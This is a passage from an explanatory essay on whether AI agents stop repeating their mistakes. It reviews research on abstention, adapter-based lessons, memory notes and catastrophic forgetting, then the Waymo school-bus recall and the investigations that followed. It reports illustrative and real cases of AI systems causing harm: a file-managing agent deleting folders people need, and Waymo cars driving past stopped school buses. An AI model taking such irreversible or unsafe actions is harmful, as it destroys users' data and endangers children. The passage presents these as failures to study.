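A mentor may not be available for every system. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with the option to do nothing. At each step, the agent either abstains, which earns 0, or follows an existing policy, which can earn at most 1 but lose any amount. Like the lender, an agent that abstains does not learn what would have happened if it had followed the policy.

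The agent knows one situation in which the policy works and assumes that rewards change gradually as situations become less familiar. It always abstains beyond a certain distance from the known situation. Within that distance, it follows the policy until results show that doing so is harmful in that area. It therefore learns by trial and error, but only where the possible loss is limited.

Liaw and Plaut prove that a limit like this is necessary, because an agent that always acts at the first step can have an infinite expected loss if extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough. They also prove that caution cannot help if every situation is far from the familiar one. The agent then has no safe way to find out whether the policy works, so it can only abstain and forgo any possible reward.

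In between, average regret falls to zero, but very slowly. With one measurement and the constants set to 1, the main part of their formula gives an upper bound of 1.9 million on total regret over a million steps. An agent that always abstained would have at most one million, so the guarantee is useful only for much longer runs.

In the model, whether a catastrophe is irreparable also depends on the length of the run. A loss of 1,000 wipes out the most an agent can earn in 1,000 steps, but over a million steps the agent could earn that back many times over. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge this limitation and suggest studying situations that an agent can never leave. A fatal crash is one example, since good driving afterwards cannot make up for it.

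## Whether AI systems stop repeating their mistakes

The mistake bounds in the previous section apply to a learner that remembers every correction. Most AI agents do not do this by default, because a language model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it. Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026) note in *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* that an agent can correct an error in one session and be just as likely to make it again in the next.

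### What counts as a repeated mistake

Suppose the agent that manages a company's files deletes a folder that nobody has opened for six months, and it turns out that the accountants need it once a year. Someone restores the folder from a backup. The agent could then repeat its mistake in three senses:

- Same task: it deletes the same folder again.
- Same type: it deletes a different folder that someone needs.
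- Same cause: it again assumes that people don't need what they rarely use, and closes an account that an auditor logs into every spring.

A note saying "keep the accounts folder" would prevent the agent from repeating its mistake on the same task, but not on other tasks. Tests that repeat the same tasks can therefore make an agent seem to have learned more than it has. An agent can also repeat a type of mistake for a new reason, for example by deleting a needed folder because it misread the name.

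Whether a lesson lasts depends on where the agent keeps it.

| Where the lesson is kept | How long it lasts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The context (the text the model reads during a session) | Until the session ends | The next session starts without it |
| Stored notes | Until someone deletes them | The agent has to find the right note, and notes take up space in the context |
| The weights (the model's parameters) | Until further training changes them | Training can damage other abilities |

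In the coding contracts experiment, the lessons were kept in the model's context, which works for nine short contracts but not for an agent that works over a long period. Kansal and colleagues found that the full records of their agent's failures on one set of 165 tasks, together with its reflections on them, were more than ten times as long as the model's context could hold.

### Training an add-on from each failure

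Kansal and colleagues developed a method called Self-Direction, which stores lessons in weights without changing the original model. After a failure, the agent reviews what it did and writes up to 24 short examples of a better procedure. It then trains a small add-on, called an adapter, on these examples. If W is a table of the model's weights, the adapter changes it to

W + BA

where A and B are much smaller tables. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers. B might have 1,000 rows and 4 columns, and A 4 rows and 1,000 columns. W and A stay fixed, so training adjusts only the 4,000 numbers in B. These start at zero, which means that the adapter has no effect until training begins. For a model with 27 billion parameters, each adapter takes up about 85 megabytes and trains in about a minute and a half on one powerful chip.

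When the agent later fails at a task, a separate program looks for an adapter from a similar task, and the agent tries again with that adapter loaded.

The researchers tested this on 185 tasks that the agent had failed, giving it each task three more times. The tasks involved answering research questions, using a computer's command line and working with simulated office software. For comparison, the same model retried the tasks without any lessons. Both versions had up to two attempts each time they were given a task. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

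| Earlier mistakes solved | Retrying without lessons | Self-Direction |
|---|---|---|
| At the first encounter | 42 of 185 | 52 of 185 |
| At the first two | 22 of 185 | 40 of 185 |
| At all three | 18 of 185 (9.7%) | 35 of 185 (18.9%) |

The lessons helped only a little at the first encounter, but the corrections lasted much better. Even so, Self-Direction did not reliably fix 150 of the 185 mistakes (about four fifths). It failed to solve 133 of them at the first encounter and solved the other 17 once but failed them again later. Most of the improvement came from the research questions, where the number solved all three times rose from 7 to 20 of 101. On the command-line tasks, it rose only from 6 to 7 of 44.

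The lessons also helped somewhat with new tasks. The agent trained 28 adapters on easy research questions it had failed, then used them on 86 harder questions it had not seen. Its success rate rose from 40.7% to 51.2%, compared with 43% when it simply tried twice. This is better evidence of learning than success on a repeated task, because the agent could not have memorised the answers.

Self-Direction gives every task to the unchanged model first and loads an adapter only after that attempt fails, so the agent can repeat an old mistake each time before correcting it. This matters little for a web search, but a later correction can't restore a permanently deleted file. The agent also has to find out that it failed, from a user, an automatic check or its own review. A lender that never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid could not use the method to correct its refusals.

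### Keeping better notes

ReMe, the system presented in *Remember Me, Refine Me* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), stores lessons as text. It has an agent attempt each training task eight times, compares the successes with the failures, and writes short notes about what made the difference. Each note describes the situation in which it applies. For a new task, the system finds the five most relevant notes and rewrites them as advice for that task.

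In a test with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, ReMe reduced the number of failures on 150 tasks that required software tools from 62 to 47. It corrected 17 failures and introduced 2 new ones. ReMe had built its first notes from 50 other tasks, so the corrections show that lessons carried over to new tasks.

Most of the benefit depended on choosing which notes to keep. When ReMe added notes from every new attempt, whether it succeeded or failed, the model's average success rate was 40.8%, barely above the 40.3% without notes. When ReMe added notes only from successes, the rate rose to 44.3%. Cao and colleagues suggest that a single failure often contains too little information to explain what went wrong, so the model draws the wrong lesson.

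ReMe therefore tests lessons from failures before it keeps them. The agent writes down what it thinks went wrong and tries again, up to three times, and ReMe stores the lesson only if a retry succeeds. It also deletes any note that the agent has used at least five times if half or fewer of those uses ended in success. With both rules, the success rate rose slightly further, to 45.2%. This testing works for tasks that an agent can safely retry, but not for irreversible mistakes.

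### Recovering from the same type of error

Agents may also learn within a single task. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene*, studied 1,403 errors, such as typing into the wrong field, that agents made while using websites and office programs. The agents recovered from 725 of them without help. The researchers then looked at pairs of errors in the same task where the agent had recovered from the earlier one before the later one began. Agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of those of a different type.

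Duan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that recovering from an error helps an agent deal with similar ones. But the same pattern could arise without any learning, because the pairs include only errors from which the agent had already recovered once. Suppose half of all errors are of easy types, with a 90% chance of recovery, and half are of hard types, with a 10% chance. An agent that learns nothing would recover from 50% of errors overall. Nine tenths of its recoveries would be from easy types, so its chance of recovering from another error of the same type would be

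0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

These figures of 82% and 50% are not far from the 76.0% and 47.5% in the study.

The speed of recovery is slightly better evidence of learning. When agents recovered from two errors of the same type, the later recovery took no more steps than the earlier one in 79.4% of cases. Without learning, either recovery would be equally likely to be faster, so the figure would be this high only if about 59% of the pairs were ties. That many ties is possible, since the typical recovery on most of these tasks took only two steps.

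In every same-type pair in this study, the agent repeated a mistake. It recovered from one error and then made another of the same type in the same task, while the record of the first was probably still in its context. The study therefore examines how well agents repair repeated mistakes, not whether they avoid them.

### When stored lessons reproduce errors

Memory can make an agent worse. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) tested several memory methods on simulated household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. One method, ExpeL, has an agent write general rules based on its past attempts. Compared with having no memory, ExpeL lowered the success rate on household tasks from 29.3% to 7.2% for an agent using Llama 4 Scout, but raised it from 72.7% to 96.7% for one using Gemma 4 31B.

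A likely reason for this difference is that the model has to write its own rules and judge when they apply, which some models do badly. Consistent with this, Cao and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's success rate rose from 44.5% to 47.8% when a larger model wrote its notes. Llama 4 Scout still benefited from another form of memory, succeeding at 41.6% of the household tasks when it stored only records of its past attempts.

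An agent can also relearn a bad rule after someone deletes it. Suppose the file agent writes the rule "folders unopened for six months are safe to delete". It follows the rule 20 times and records each clean-up as a success because nobody complains that day. Later someone notices the problem and deletes the rule. When the agent next reviews its records for lessons, it finds the 20 apparent successes and writes the same rule again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou call this error reproduction.

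Their remedy, Anti-Persistence, keeps records of past attempts but not the rules drawn from them. For each new task, the agent finds relevant records and either uses them directly or writes fresh guidance from them, which it discards when the task ends. The table shows average success over three models and three sets of tasks.

| What the agent keeps | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
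| Rules | 49.0% |
| Records and rules | 49.3% |
| Records | 53.5% |
| Records, with temporary guidance for each task | 59.9% |

On average, agents did better with any kind of memory than with none, but they did worse when they kept both rules and records than when they kept records alone. In a more direct comparison, the only difference was whether the agent stored or discarded its guidance. Discarding it was better in all four combinations of model and task set, by 3 to 28 percentage points.

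The evidence for a feedback loop, in which errors lead to more errors, is weaker than the evidence that discarding guidance helps. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou labelled a rule as suspect if tasks that used it had a success rate at least five points lower than tasks that did not. In most settings, rules that the agent derived from work done under a suspect rule were more likely to be suspect. But hard tasks could make both rules look bad, and the researchers describe this result as an association, not proof of a cause. In a separate test on 30 tasks, they gave an agent deliberately wrong instructions. It succeeded on 20% of tasks with the wrong instructions, 23% with none and 40% with correct ones, so the wrong instructions did little immediate damage. Anti-Persistence can't rule out the feedback loop, because the agent's records still contain whatever it did under bad guidance.

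Self-Direction seems to contradict these results, since it stores lessons permanently and still improves success. Timing may explain the difference. Self-Direction uses a stored lesson only after the unchanged model has failed, so a bad lesson cannot spoil a task that the model would have solved anyway. An agent that reads its stored rules before every task lacks this protection. Both studies also found that loosely related lessons do harm. Kansal and colleagues report that an adapter from the wrong task made their agent worse than no adapter, and one model in the memory study did worse with ten past attempts in its context than with five.

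### Updates that break what worked

Changing the model's own weights is the most lasting way to store a lesson, but the same weights also support everything else the model can do. A very small model shows the problem. Suppose it multiplies two inputs by two weights and adds the results:

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Both weights, w₁ and w₂, start at 1. For the inputs (1, 1), the output is 2, which is correct. For the inputs (1, 0), the output is 1, but it should be 3. Training on this mistake alone raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ unchanged, because w₂ is multiplied by zero. The model now gets (1, 0) right, but its output for (1, 1) has changed from 2 to 4.

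Researchers call a severe loss of old abilities during new training "catastrophic forgetting". It can sometimes be avoided. Training the small model on the old and new cases together would find w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1, which get both cases right. For a large model, however, developers cannot include every old case, and they may not know which ones the new training will affect.

Self-Direction avoids overwriting old abilities by keeping the original model fixed and giving each lesson its own adapter. Kansal and colleagues found that separate adapters worked better than a single adapter trained on all the lessons. But the agent lost some of its existing ability when the program that chooses adapters accepted ones from tasks that were only slightly similar.

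An update that corrects more failures than it adds can still increase risk. ReMe corrected 17 failures and added 2. If each corrected failure had a loss of 1 and each new one had a loss of 10, the total loss from these cases would rise from 17 to 20. Developers can rerun old test cases before releasing an update to look for new failures, but, by the rule of three, a clean result cannot rule out a rare one.

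### One mistake in many copies

A company can run thousands of copies of the same model, all with the same weights and therefore the same faults. Suppose 100,000 people each use a model once a day, and a certain mistake occurs in 1 of every 10,000 uses. If the company takes two weeks to notice and fix the mistake, it will happen about 140 times. A new employee who made the same mistake might make it once or twice before a colleague pointed it out.

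Once a fix exists, models have an advantage over people because the company can update every copy within days, while people have to learn the lesson one by one. An adapter from Self-Direction could also be copied to every agent that uses the same model. It would not work with a different model, whereas text notes can carry over from one model to another.

Experiments suggest that models share some failures but not others. The coding contracts experiment used 193 programming tasks that every model then in the study had failed. Some of those tasks may be hard for any system, and two models can fail the same task in different ways, in which case their disagreement would at least be a warning. Duan and colleagues found more variety among three models on tasks where all three had made errors. Of the tasks where at least one model recovered from all its errors, all three did so in 7.8%, and only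 one did in 52.9%. Another model could therefore often have recovered where the first one did not.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers over the same distance, but a particular error can keep recurring without showing up in the overall crash rate. In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around such a bus. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation on 17 October (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

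Waymo found that one of its updates had caused some of these violations, and explained the fault in a filing to the regulator NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's cars already had features to stop them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and these had not caused this problem before. A software release dated 20 August 2025 then changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car stopped for a school bus was in the way, and the car drove on. Since the fault came from combining an old feature with a new one, a test of the new predictions alone could easily have missed it.

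All 3,067 vehicles covered by the recall had the faulty software. Waymo detected the first known case through its monitoring on 22 September, identified the cause in October and installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. The fleet could therefore repeat the mistake for eight weeks after the first known case. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and said it had caused no collisions.

In late November, Tanya Topka, director of NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, wrote to Waymo about a letter in which the Austin school district had documented 19 violations in that city alone. At least seven of them were not among the 12 citations, so either they had another cause or Waymo had not linked them to the fault.

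Violations continued after the fix. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the Austin district had counted 20 by 1 December, and School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* gives a total of 24 by mid-January 2026. Allowing for school holidays, this is roughly one violation per school week after the fix, compared with about one and a half before it. With such small numbers, the difference could be due to chance. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the total in Atlanta rose from six in early December to nine by late January.

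At least one of the later violations had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. It then asked a remote assistant, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. The car had acted as a cautious agent should by asking for help when it was unsure. The mistake was the assistant's, so a software change that corrected only the August fault could not have prevented it.

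Waymo argues that its cars behave better around school buses than human drivers do. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, the company points out that people in Austin used to commit more than 10,000 school bus violations a year. Five other vehicles also passed the bus on 12 January. Waymo's 24 violations in about five months would come to about 48 in a ten-month school year, or 0.5% of 10,000. At that rate, its cars do better than human drivers only if they make up more than about 0.5% of the traffic that meets school buses in Austin. The true threshold is higher, because the district has since reduced violations by human drivers.

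Waymo also collected data with the Austin district on the light patterns of the district's buses, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. The company now says it has received no citations since March 2026. This is probably more than luck, because the August fault alone led to 12 citations in about seven weeks, a rate that would have produced about 34 in the roughly 20 weeks of school between the end of March and early November. However, citations depend on cameras and the police, and the first known case of the August fault did not lead to one. The cars may also have met fewer school buses.

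In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new investigation, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the 2025 fix had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. In the early Austin count, however, 19 of the first 24 violations came before the end of November 2025. The counts may differ because NHTSA is including later incidents or other cities, or counting only cars that first slowed or stopped. According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026), the agency will also look for the causes of the violations that followed the fix. The NTSB is conducting a separate investigation, which it expected to take 12 to 14 months from January 2026.
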